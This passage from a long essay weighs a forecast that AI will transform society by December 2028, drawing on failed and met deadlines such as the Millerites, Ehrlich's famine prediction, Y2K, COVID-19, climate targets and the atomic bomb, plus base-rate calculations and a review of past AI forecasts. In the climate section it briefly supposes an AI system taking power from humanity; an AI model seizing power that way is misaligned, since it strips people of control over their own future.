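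Language has the same kind of hidden difficulty. Michie borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". Readers know at once that "they" means the councilmen. If the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", "they" means the women. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a computer needs some knowledge of politics to work out which group "they" refers to.

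These mistakes were hard to see in advance. In 1955, McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and a colleague at IBM proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College studying how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge that the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate of its day, because the four had built working computers and theories and had divided the problem into sensible parts. Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, proved much more accurate.

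Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", which is progress through known methods and more resources, from "insight", which needs new ideas. People can often predict how long grind will take, but not when an insight will come. They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem with no predictable date. AI has since helped to prove it, so AI can now contribute some of the missing ideas. Insights could therefore come faster, but a forecaster still cannot know how many more are needed.

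People could repeat the chess mistake with mathematics and programming. Both are difficult for people, but a computer can often check the results, which makes it easier to train AI on them. Patel's essay of November 2026 argues that AI's sudden success in mathematics suggests it will have similar success in AI research. If AI research depends more on judging which slow and expensive experiments to run, the comparison may mislead as chess did.

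But this mistake is harder to make now than it was in 1957. Deep Blue only played chess, while the models that prove theorems also write programs, answer medical questions and understand Winograd's sentences. The AI Futures Project also distinguishes skill at AI research from general ability, and its account of how the first leads to the second is close to what Good proposed in 1959.

AI's remaining weaknesses may be larger than they look. Much of the economy depends on people who build, repair, carry and care for things, and AI is still much better with words and symbols than with physical objects. A forecaster who expects superintelligence to solve this in a few months should explain why it will be easier than it was for researchers in the 1960s, who also thought it was a detail.

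## Compare the claim with short deadlines in other fields

Most early AI forecasters set deadlines decades away, so their record is little help in judging deadlines of a few years. Other fields have had many short deadlines, and six well-known cases cover most of the possible outcomes. The event may never happen, happen late or happen on time, or people may act on the warning and be unable to agree afterwards whether the danger was real.

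### William Miller and the year 1843

William Miller, a former army captain who lived in rural New York State, believed that the Bible gave the date of Christ's return. He explained his reasoning in *William Miller's Apology and Defence* (1845), after the date had passed. The Bible mentions several long periods measured in days. Like many Protestant commentators, Miller read each day as a year, and he took his starting dates from standard works of chronology:

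- 2,300 days, from 457 BC
- "seven times", or 2,520 days, from 677 BC
- 1,335 days, from AD 508

Miller calculated that all three periods ended in about 1843. (Strictly, the first two end in 1844, because there was no year 0.) The agreement between the calculations is weak confirmation, because he chose the starting events himself and all three assume that a day stands for a year. The AI forecasts of November 2026 have a milder form of this weakness, since several depend on METR's study of one company.

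Miller reached his conclusion in 1818, and for a long time he would say only that Christ would come "about the year 1843". The forecast became more exact as the date approached. In 1842 some of his colleagues preached the exact year and criticised him for adding an "if". That December he announced that Christ would come between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844. He estimated that some 50,000 people came to share his belief.

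The window closed and nothing happened. Many followers left, but others took up a new date, 22 October 1844. The historian Heath (2012) attributes this date to a preacher called Samuel Snow. Miller held back until two or three weeks beforehand, then accepted the date, partly because so many others had.

Two of his followers described that autumn in *Voices Out of the Silence*. Luther Boutelle, a lecturer, remembered farmers leaving their crops in the fields and believers selling their property to pay other people's debts. The movement's newspaper printed a huge edition that its staff expected to be the last. Hiram Edson, a farmer, waited with his friends until midnight on the 22nd, and then they "wept, and wept, till the day dawn".

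### What believers do when the date passes

Many of the disappointed Millerites joined other sects or stopped expecting the end of the world, according to Heath. Boutelle found about seventy of them living in one house, with all their money in a milk pan, and persuaded them to go home and look after their families. He decided that the Bible had foretold a time of waiting and went back to preaching.

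Edson kept the date but changed the event. On 23 October, he became convinced that Christ had entered the inner room of a sanctuary in heaven the day before, instead of returning to earth. Nobody could check this claim, and it became a foundation of the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Edson also set new dates for the Second Coming, August 1845 and later 19 May 1850, as Strayer reports in *Edson, Hiram*. Miller still believed that Christ would come soon, but he rejected reinterpretations like Edson's, writing that "to contend that we were not mistaken, is dishonest".

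The popular idea that a failed prophecy makes believers more fervent comes mainly from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study of a much later group. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter studied the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her group in flying saucers. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group without revealing their purpose. They reported that its members had made little effort to recruit anyone beforehand, but that when no flood came they kept their belief and began seeking converts. Festinger proposed that people feel distress, which he called cognitive dissonance, when facts contradict a belief for which they have given up a great deal, and that winning converts relieves this distress.

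Festinger's own papers, which an archive recently unsealed, contradict much of this account. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, found that the group had been recruiting for months. Martin's main follower, a doctor called Charles Laughead, had sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. The researchers' notes also describe "a vigorous attempt to sell" the message to some teenage visitors. The group broke up soon after the prophecy failed. Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a spaceman to pick her up. None of the 24 volumes of her later teachings describes the prophecy.

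The researchers had also influenced what they were studying. Martin believed Riecken was a spiritual authority. On the night the prophecy failed, he openly doubted her, walked out, and came back saying that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message explaining why God had spared the world only after he returned.

Some people think Kelly goes too far. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, for *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that the focus on recruiting was rather narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their belief in UFOs. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *debunking when prophecy fails* objected, more wittily, that Festinger's team behaved as its own theory predicts, by campaigning for the theory after its prediction failed.

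Even so, most groups do not seem to survive a failed date. Kelly's *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) reviews the published case studies and finds that collapse is the most common outcome, even though scholars are more likely to notice the groups that survive. Groups that based a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, as the Millerites did with the Bible, fared better than groups that relied on a leader's private revelations.

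The way believers behave after a date has passed suggests what to watch for in December 2028, though it isn't evidence for or against the next forecast. One warning sign would be a forecaster claiming, as Edson did, that the transformation happened in a form nobody can observe. Setting a new date is not a bad sign in itself. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later, and it published reasons that other people could check.

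### Famine in the 1970s

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. His reasoning was plausible. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and he thought farmers could not keep up. He also had recent evidence, since droughts in 1965 and 1966 had left India dependent on American grain.

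Famines killed many people in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, but far fewer than hundreds of millions. The world's death rate fell from 13 per 1,000 people a year in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90, according to an encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*. The population has more than doubled since the book came out, and people eat 24% more calories each. Nobody keeps an official count of deaths from hunger. In 2009 Ehrlich suggested a total of 200–300 million, but over about forty years instead of ten.

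Ehrlich compared population growth with harvests, but he had good figures only for population. His guess about harvests was already out of date. New varieties of wheat raised India's crop from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. The calculation behind the two-year AI claim also depends on two trends. AI makes research faster, but the remaining problems may become harder. A forecaster who measures only the first trend could repeat Ehrlich's mistake.

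Plant breeders had begun their work in the 1940s, before Ehrlich's warning, and he had said that no new programme could stop the deaths. His defenders therefore also can't say that the warning prevented the famine.

His advice could have done great harm. The book praised a proposal to stop sending food to countries that seemed beyond saving. Demsas (2026) points out in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that Ehrlich also wanted the United States to provide helicopters and surgical instruments for a campaign of forced sterilisation in India. A forecast needs much stronger evidence when acting on it would be cruel or irreversible than when acting on it would do little harm and be easy to undo.

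### The year-2000 computer fault

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so 1975 became 75. On 1 January 2000, many programs would read 00 as 1900. A bank's computer might treat a new loan as a century overdue. Unlike Miller's date, this one was certain, and anyone could show the fault by setting a computer's clock forward. But nobody knew how many systems would fail, or whether the failures would spread and cut off electricity or money.

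By common estimates, companies and governments spent $300–600 billion finding and repairing the fault. Few serious failures followed. A ground station for American spy satellites had trouble processing data for a few days. In Sheffield, a hospital laboratory's software miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

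People who worked on the repairs say the repairs are why so little happened. Their tests had found faults in payroll, billing and banking systems that would have caused errors. The US Senate committee that followed the work titled its final report "Crisis Averted".

Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin reply that the danger was never very large. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet did about as well. Many small businesses and schools also did little, and most had no serious trouble.

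But this comparison is not entirely fair. Countries that spent less also tended to rely less on old programs, and they used equipment and software that manufacturers elsewhere had already fixed. Their staff could also repair a small failure in an hour without reporting it.

Both sides are probably partly right. The repairs must have prevented many expensive errors, because engineers had seen them in tests. But if the fault could have brought down a modern economy, the countries that made the fewest repairs should have suffered much more than they did.

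### COVID-19 in early 2020

The warnings about COVID-19 had a much shorter deadline. In February and March 2020, epidemiologists said that hospitals could run out of space within weeks because cases were doubling every few days. Italy's confirmed cases rose eightfold in nine days, from 1,128 on 29 February to 9,172 on 9 March, which is three doublings. Some of the rise came from extra testing, but deaths were increasing quickly too. The mechanism was also clear. Each infected person passed the virus to two or three others, and hardly anyone was immune.

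If cases double every three days, they double ten times in a month, which multiplies them by 1,024. People in a country with a few hundred Covid cases could feel safe a month before disaster. The measured growth rate was a much better guide than an outside view based on the obvious reference class, earlier scares about new diseases. SARS, caused by a related virus, had killed fewer than 800 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, and several other alarms had come to little.

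The warnings were right about the hospitals, and northern Italy ran short of intensive-care beds in March. But if cases had kept growing at the same rate, Italy would have had more than nine million confirmed cases by 8 April, and it had about 139,000. The government had locked the country down on 9 March, and many people had already begun to stay at home.

In Britain, researchers at Imperial College London estimated on 16 March 2020 that about 510,000 people would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The government ordered a lockdown a week later, and deaths did not pass 100,000 until January 2021. People still argue about how much of the difference came from the lockdown and how much from changes people would have made anyway.

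### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If people act on a warning and nothing happens, the warning may have worked, or the danger may never have been large. Counting every such case as a failed forecast would be unfair, but counting them all as successes would mean an alarmist could never be wrong.

One way to tell is to look at what the forecaster said beforehand. Imperial College gave its figure for a country that did nothing, so a lower number of deaths in a country under lockdown doesn't contradict it. Ehrlich, by contrast, said that no response would help. Another way is to look at places that did not respond, as the sceptics did with Italy and the year-2000 fault. Sometimes the harm begins before people act. COVID-19 had already filled hospitals by the time governments closed schools, so few people doubt that it was dangerous.

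These checks will be harder to apply to AI. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, so if they all paused at once, none would be left for comparison. If they paused before AI could do a company's research, there would also be no harm yet to examine. The argument could then go on for decades, as it has about the year-2000 fault. This is another reason to define a slowdown in advance.

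### "Twelve years" to save the climate

A deadline can also be a date by which people must act. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a report on global warming of 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level. The IPCC said warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years away, if it continued at the current rate. News outlets soon ran headlines saying the world had 12 years to prevent a catastrophe.

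Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, explain how a range became a deadline:

1. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without saying how much warming was dangerous.
2. They later chose a limit, first 2 °C and then, in the Paris Agreement of 2015, also 1.5 °C.
3. Warming rises roughly in line with all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so scientists could turn the limit into a budget of remaining emissions.
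4. Dividing the budget by a year's emissions gave the time left, which some research institutes displayed on countdown clocks.

For example, the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 580 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C. Emissions were about 42 billion tonnes a year, so the budget would last about 14 years. For a two-in-three chance, the budget was 420 billion tonnes, or ten years. These calculations are sensible, but they don't show that anything sudden happens when the budget runs out. More warming does more damage, and going from 1.5 °C to 1.6 °C is harmful in much the same way as going from 1.4 °C to 1.5 °C.

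The 2030 date was still a useful guide to action. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, called the deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". In the IPCC's scenarios that kept warming close to 1.5 °C, emissions fell to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030.

Asayama and colleagues worry about how such deadlines affect politics. Leaders who cannot meet one may try to extend it. They might redefine the target to let temperatures exceed it for a while, or reflect sunlight away from the Earth, which would hide the warming while emissions continued. Talk of an emergency could help justify authoritarian government. People may also neglect concerns that the deadline leaves out, such as whether a policy is fair. Worst of all, if the date passes without a visible disaster, the public may stop believing climate scientists.

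The paper gives reasons to expect these effects but does not measure them, and it accepts that the deadline may have helped inspire the school strikes for the climate. The danger of crying wolf is easy to believe, though, because it had happened before. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay called "Three years to safeguard our climate". They wrote that if emissions were still rising or level after 2020, the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable". When the three years ended in June 2020, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked, "Now what?" Emissions fell during the pandemic and then rose again, while campaigners were already counting down to 2030.

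Four of the 12 years remain. The year 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, although the IPCC's limit refers to an average over decades. The physical forecast therefore looks sound, and the world may well cross the limit near the early end of the forecast range.

Some versions of the AI claim are deadlines of this kind, because they give people two years to act before it is too late. The comparison with climate deadlines could make the AI claim look weaker than it is, because people could lose the chance to correct their mistakes if an AI system took power from humanity. A forecaster who says "too late" should explain what people could do the day before the deadline that they could not do the day after.

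### The British estimate of the atomic bomb

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. The British government set up the MAUD committee to investigate. In July 1941 the committee reported that about 11 kilograms would make a bomb as powerful as 1,800 tons of TNT. It thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, about two and a half years away, if no major and entirely unforeseen difficulty arose.

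Nobody had produced a nuclear chain reaction or separated more than a trace of uranium-235. But physicists had measured what happens when neutrons hit uranium and knew several separation methods that might work on a large scale. The remaining task was mostly what Armstrong and colleagues call grind, an enormous amount of work with methods that people already understood in principle.

The United States took over most of the work. The project cost about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. A uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, about 19 months after the committee's date. The bomb contained around 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, six times the committee's figure, and was about eight times as powerful as the committee had predicted. The committee had estimated that its separation plant would cost £5 million, about a hundredth of what the Americans spent, although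 they paid for several methods at once and for a plutonium bomb. The committee was right that a bomb could be built during the war, even though nearly all its numbers were wrong.

The date depended on a decision to spend the money. German scientists had begun their own research in 1939, but in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the project stayed small. That forecast helped make itself true, as did the British one, which encouraged the Americans to build a bomb. Forecasts that AI will soon do its own research could have a similar effect if they lead investors and governments to fund the attempt.

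The bomb took about two-thirds longer than the committee expected. If the AI Futures Project's forecast of an SAR by the end of 2027 were off by the same proportion, the SAR would arrive in about October 2028. That would leave only two months of the two-year window for it to change society. One project isn't enough to show how much to adjust other forecasts, but it shows that a technical forecast can be right about what is possible and still miss a two-year deadline.

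### What the met deadlines had in common

Four features help explain why some of these deadlines turned out better than others. The table also shows how far the AI claim shares them.

| Deadline | Measured rate | Known mechanism | Resources committed | Room for people to respond | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, 1843 and 1844 | No | No | None that could affect it | None | Missed |
| Ehrlich, 1970s | For population, not for harvests | Partly | To growing more food | Yes, though Ehrlich denied it | Missed |
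| Year-2000 fault | Date certain, number of failures unknown | Yes | To repairs | Several years | Little harm, for disputed reasons |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Yes | To slowing the virus, but late | A few weeks | Met, until people slowed the spread |
| Climate, 2030 | Yes | Yes | To cutting emissions, but too little | 12 years | Still open |
| MAUD, end of 1943 | For the physics, not for production | Yes | To building the bomb | Very little, because it was secret | About 19 months late |
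| AI, December 2028 | Partly | Partly | To building AI | Some | Still open |

A measured rate was most useful when it described the cause of the predicted event. The doubling time of COVID-19 did this, but Ehrlich could not work out the future food supply from population growth. The AI claim's closest equivalent to a measured rate is the estimated speed-up at Anthropic. That estimate comes from a single company and does not show whether the gain will keep growing.

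The mechanism behind the AI claim is also only partly understood. AI does help people build better AI, so the claim is far better supported than Miller's was. But epidemiologists in March 2020 could estimate how many people each patient would infect, and nobody has an equally good estimate of how much further progress each improvement in AI will produce.

The AI claim is strongest on resources. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres, and many of the best researchers are trying to bring the transformation about. This makes AI more like the atomic bomb than the year-2000 fault, where people spent the money on prevention.

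People also have some room to respond to the forecast, since companies could pause or governments could make them. That lowers the chance that the event happens by the deadline, although competition between companies and countries makes a pause difficult. The people who had the most to lose from the atomic bomb never heard the forecast, so they could not respond to it.

The AI claim resembles the MAUD estimate in the resources behind it and Ehrlich's forecast in its evidence, which measures one of two competing trends much better than the other. It also predicts more than the MAUD committee did. The committee only had to estimate when a device would exist, while a two-year claim about society must also allow time for people to use the technology. COVID-19 changed daily life within weeks, but its spread didn't depend on people buying a product or learning to use it.

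Counting the outcomes in the table would not give a reliable probability, because the six cases are not a random sample of short deadlines. They are famous because they were dramatic, and another writer could choose six that were all met or six that all failed. The four features are also less certain than the table makes them look, because it is easy to find a pattern in six cases when the outcomes are already known.

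## Turn the history into a starting probability

AI's own history is easier to turn into a probability than the six deadlines in other fields. Researchers began working on thinking machines with the Dartmouth project of 1956, and AI has not transformed society in any of the 70 years since. That count is enough to calculate a starting probability.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Dividing successes by trials gives certainty after a single sunrise. For AI, the same method gives a zero chance, however short the record is.

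Laplace's solution treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumes at the start that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. For AI, a trial can be a year, and every trial so far has failed. The calculation has three steps:

1. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1).
2. By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1).
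3. Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that m more trials fail after n failures, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is whatever remains, m/(n + m + 1).

After 70 failed years, the chance of success within the next two is 2/73, or about 3%.

Research in the 1950s may have little to do with today's AI, so the count could start later. The current boom began in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Counting from then gives 14 failed years and a chance of 2/17, or about 12%. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives four failed years and a chance of 2/7, or about 29%. The highest of the three answers is ten times the lowest only because the starting dates differ.

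The length of a trial can matter too. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two hypothetical seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 48%. The paper's corrected formula does not depend on the length of a trial. After T years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next t years is t/(T + t). For AI, the correction changes the estimates little, giving 2.8% when counting from 1956 and 12.5% when counting from 2012.

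The correction doesn't fix the main problem. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula, like Laplace's, works poorly when there was reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. Both conditions hold for the count from 2012.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule gives any project a 50% chance of success in its first year. For the Dartmouth researchers' work on AI, it also implies a 91% chance of success within ten years. Those odds are implausibly high for such an ambitious project, and an estimate that starts far too high stays too high for a long time.

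Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced the 50% with a more realistic figure. A prior is the probability a person assigns before considering some piece of evidence. Davidson was forecasting AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In his basic model, if the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, the chance in the next year after n years without success is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2.

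To choose N, Davidson looked at several reference classes. In one, he listed 11 major achievements of science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. After he adjusted for having picked successes, the list suggested a first-year chance of about 1/300. A more optimistic reading gave 1/50. He settled on 1/300 as his central figure, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

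The table applies both methods to the two years from December 2026.

| Counting from | Failed years | Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, the first digital computers | 81 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth project | 70 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 26 | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 2012, the start of the current boom | 14 | 11.8% | 0.6% |
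| 2022, ChatGPT | 4 | 28.6% | 0.7% |

In the last column the starting date hardly matters, because a person who never expected quick success learns little from a few more decades of failure. The high figures under Laplace's rule come mostly from its assumption about the first year. To get 12% by counting from 2012, a person has to accept that AI had an even chance of transforming society in the first year of the boom.

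The long record of failure is also only weak evidence against short deadlines, though people often cite it. Seventy years without success lower Davidson's yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who gives AGI a very low chance is therefore relying mainly on a belief that it was always likely to take centuries, and should be ready to defend it.

Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, because far more researchers and computing power are devoted to AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also counted trials in two other ways: each 1% increase in the total years of work researchers had put into AI, and each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop a single AI system. Both were growing fast, so many trials would fit into a short time. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computing.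 Combining the three, he got about 8%, though he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

These figures cover the 16 years from 2020. Spread evenly, 8% comes to about 1% for each two-year period and 15% to about 2%. Even the highest estimate in his main results, 28% by 2036, comes to about 4% per period.

The computing figures are now out of date. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing, and companies passed that mark years ago. Faster growth means more trials in the next two years, but also more failed trials since 2020, so it changes the estimate less than the extra future trials alone would.

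A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's model, called the model useless, arguing that research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success would help estimate the chances of later ones. Research does usually proceed in steps, and AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than it is now. Davidson tested models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. After about 50 years, these models gave yearly chances of AGI within a factor of two of his simpler model's. But they assumed no knowledge of how many steps remained, which people disagree about today.

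### "Always two years away"

An expected wait can stay the same as time passes without anyone having made a mistake. Someone rolling a die until it shows a six should expect to need six rolls, and after ten failures should still expect to need six more. The hazard rate, here the chance of a six on the next roll given that none has come up yet, is always one in six. People often dismiss a new deadline by saying that the great change is always two years away, but that pattern alone doesn't show that the forecasts were mistaken.

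A forecaster may think of AI in the same way and assume that the needed advance could come in any year. If the hazard rate is h per year, the chance that the advance has not come after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. A 50% chance within two years requires a hazard rate of about 29% per year, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The forecaster could repeat "50% within two years" every two years without contradiction.

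Everyone knows the chance of rolling a six, but the forecaster's 29% is a guess, and each failure makes it less believable. If the guess is right, five two-year windows in a row will pass without the event only once in 32 times (½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½).

How much trust the forecaster should lose after a miss depends on the alternative. Suppose a reader is undecided between the forecaster, who gives each window a 50% chance, and a sceptic, who gives each window a 5% chance. After each miss, the reader multiplies their trust in each person by the probability that person gave to a miss (50% for the forecaster, 95% for the sceptic), then rescales the two results so they add up to 100%.

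| Windows missed in a row | Trust in the forecaster | Reader's chance for the next window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 28% |
| 1 | 34% | 21% |
| 2 | 22% | 15% |
| 3 | 13% | 11% |
| 4 | 7% | 8% |
| 5 | 4% | 7% |

One missed deadline is a modest reason to doubt a forecaster's method, and five are close to decisive. But even five misses don't lower the chance for the next window below the sceptic's 5%, so they are no argument that the event will never happen.

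The test needs forecasts whose windows have closed and do not overlap. Someone who has said "two years" every month since last December has made about a dozen forecasts but has not yet missed a deadline. The forecasts should also come from one person or one method, because somebody will always predict a transformation within two years, and those people's failures are weak evidence about a newcomer with different reasons.

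Most importantly, the forecaster must actually have given 50%. Ord (2026) calculated in *Broad Timelines* that Kokotajlo's forecast at the time gave transformative AI only a 28% chance of arriving during the US presidential term that ends in January 2029. A forecaster who gives 28% to each of five windows should see all five fail about one time in five, so that result would do little to discredit the forecaster. The November 2026 forecasts are bolder, so they will be easier to test.

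Someone who relied only on the record of failure would expect a longer wait after each uneventful year. Under Laplace's rule, after n years without success, it takes another n + 1 years to reach an even chance, so each uneventful year moves the median date two years later. Published forecasts of human-level AI used to move later more slowly. In 2016 Muehlhauser looked at a chart of them and estimated that the median had moved about one year later per calendar year, as it would with a constant hazard rate.

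Recent forecasts no longer stay the same distance away, though they may have other faults. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date moved 13 years earlier between two rounds held a year apart.

### Choosing the reference class

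The calculations so far treat AI as a long research project. A person could instead compare it with the great changes in human history, with unsolved problems or with failed prophecies, and each comparison would give a different starting probability. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people in the crowd paid to get in. The chance that Alfred, who is in the crowd, didn't pay seems to be 99%. But he used to be a Boy Scout, and nine of the ten former Scouts there paid, which lowers the chance to 10%. He is also Canadian, and two of the three Canadians there paid, which makes it 33%. The best class would be Canadian former Scouts, but Alfred is the only one in the crowd.

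Like Alfred, AI that does research is the only clear member of its class. Davidson's wider classes have more members but are harder to justify. He calculated that if history contains two changes as large as AGI would bring, the yearly chance of AGI should be below 1/130. The rate at which mathematicians had resolved well-known conjectures suggests about 1/170. This class had the best data, but Davidson considered it the least informative because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

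Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks for someone who makes many predictions. A hospital with two conflicting models of which patients will return can check what happened to the patients on whom the models disagree, and correct at least one of the models. Someone forecasting a single event can't do this. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also affects accounts that treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency.

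A reference class of past predictions is also biased because people remember wrong dates for thinking machines better than wrong claims that a task would stay beyond computers for decades. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay whose author expected AGI to take decades, describes a "rich recent history" of confident claims of the second kind that AI soon proved wrong. Forecasters are also more likely to publish a prediction when its date is near, so published dates probably make it look as if the field expected AI sooner than it did. Laplace's rule avoids this bias because it counts years and ignores predictions.

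### Should this number be the anchor?

The strongest reason to distrust a base rate is that it does not account for progress. The count from 1956 would give 3% even if computers still could not play chess. It would also give 3% for both an SAR and a fully transformed economy, although the SAR would probably come earlier. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the related objection that the rule assumes the same chance in every trial, when better technology should make success more likely over time.

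The Riemann hypothesis shows how badly a starting probability based on history can fail. At the end of 2025 it had been open for 166 years, so Laplace's rule gave it a 1/168 chance of being proved in the following year. Davidson's figure for conjectures in general was almost the same. It was proved in November 2026 because AI had changed how mathematicians work, a change that couldn't be detected by counting past years. This is one example chosen with hindsight, and most conjectures with such odds do stay open for another year. But a base rate is least reliable when the process behind it has just changed, and many people believe AI research has just changed in this way.

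Davidson acknowledged that his model leaves out all evidence about how close researchers are to AGI, and that some people consider this the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best AI systems were far from AGI. With the systems of 2026, the same omission could easily make the figures too low.

A starting probability is still useful. People who begin with a detailed story about 2027 can't easily notice how much they have to believe for it to come true. If they begin with a low probability instead, they have to say which evidence changed their estimate and by how much. They also have to choose which year to count from, a choice that usually goes unstated. Two people who disagree about a deadline may find that one is counting from 1956 and the other from 2012.

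About 3% is a reasonable starting probability for the two-year window. Someone who agrees with Davidson that ambitious research usually takes a very long time could start at 1%, and someone who thinks the relevant work began in 2012 could start at 12%. The choice matters less as the evidence gets stronger. To move from 3% to 50%, a person needs evidence about 35 times as likely to appear if the transformation is coming by December 2028 as if it isn't. Starting from 12%, evidence seven or eight times as likely is enough.

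## Check how recent short forecasts about AI have turned out

A starting probability doesn't depend on who is making the forecast. Several people in today's debate set deadlines for their earlier predictions about AI, and many of those deadlines have passed. In the table, "too early" means the event happened after the forecaster's deadline.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2015: Tesla's cars will drive themselves completely in about two years | End of 2017 | Wrong |
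| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis next year | End of 2020 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2020: AI vastly smarter than people in under five years | July 2025 | Wrong |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021: a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026 | 2022 to 2026 | Mostly right |
| Matt Clifford, 2023: AI could help people to kill many others in two years | June 2025 | Impossible to settle |
| Dario Amodei, 2023: AI could talk like an educated person for an hour in two or three years | August 2026 | Right |
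| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than the smartest person next year, or within two years | April 2026 | Wrong |
| Amodei, 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Too early |
| Amodei, 2025: AI may write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Impossible to settle |

### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He wrote it one year at a time, treating his guesses about each year as fact when he predicted the next. He went through the results with Clara Collier in a 2026 interview for Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

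He got a lot right. He expected that by 2025 companies would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering, which is how today's reasoning models improved. He expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by then, and the real number is over a billion.

His worst miss was predicting that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate networks for rival political camps. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but most were late. Some things happened sooner than he expected. As Astral Codex Ten notes, the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024, and an AI played the negotiation game Diplomacy well three years ahead of his date.

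In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions. The reader rated 19 as right, 9 as partly right or unclear, and 7 as wrong. The share rated fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grades are rough, because the reader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed some after hearing from Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. The technical predictions seemed to do better than the social ones, which matters for a claim about society.

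The essay is also famous because its predictions did well. Other people wrote stories in 2021 about the future of AI that get little attention now. Still, most of the essay's predictions were too specific to come true by luck alone, and Kokotajlo deserves more trust than a forecaster with no record.

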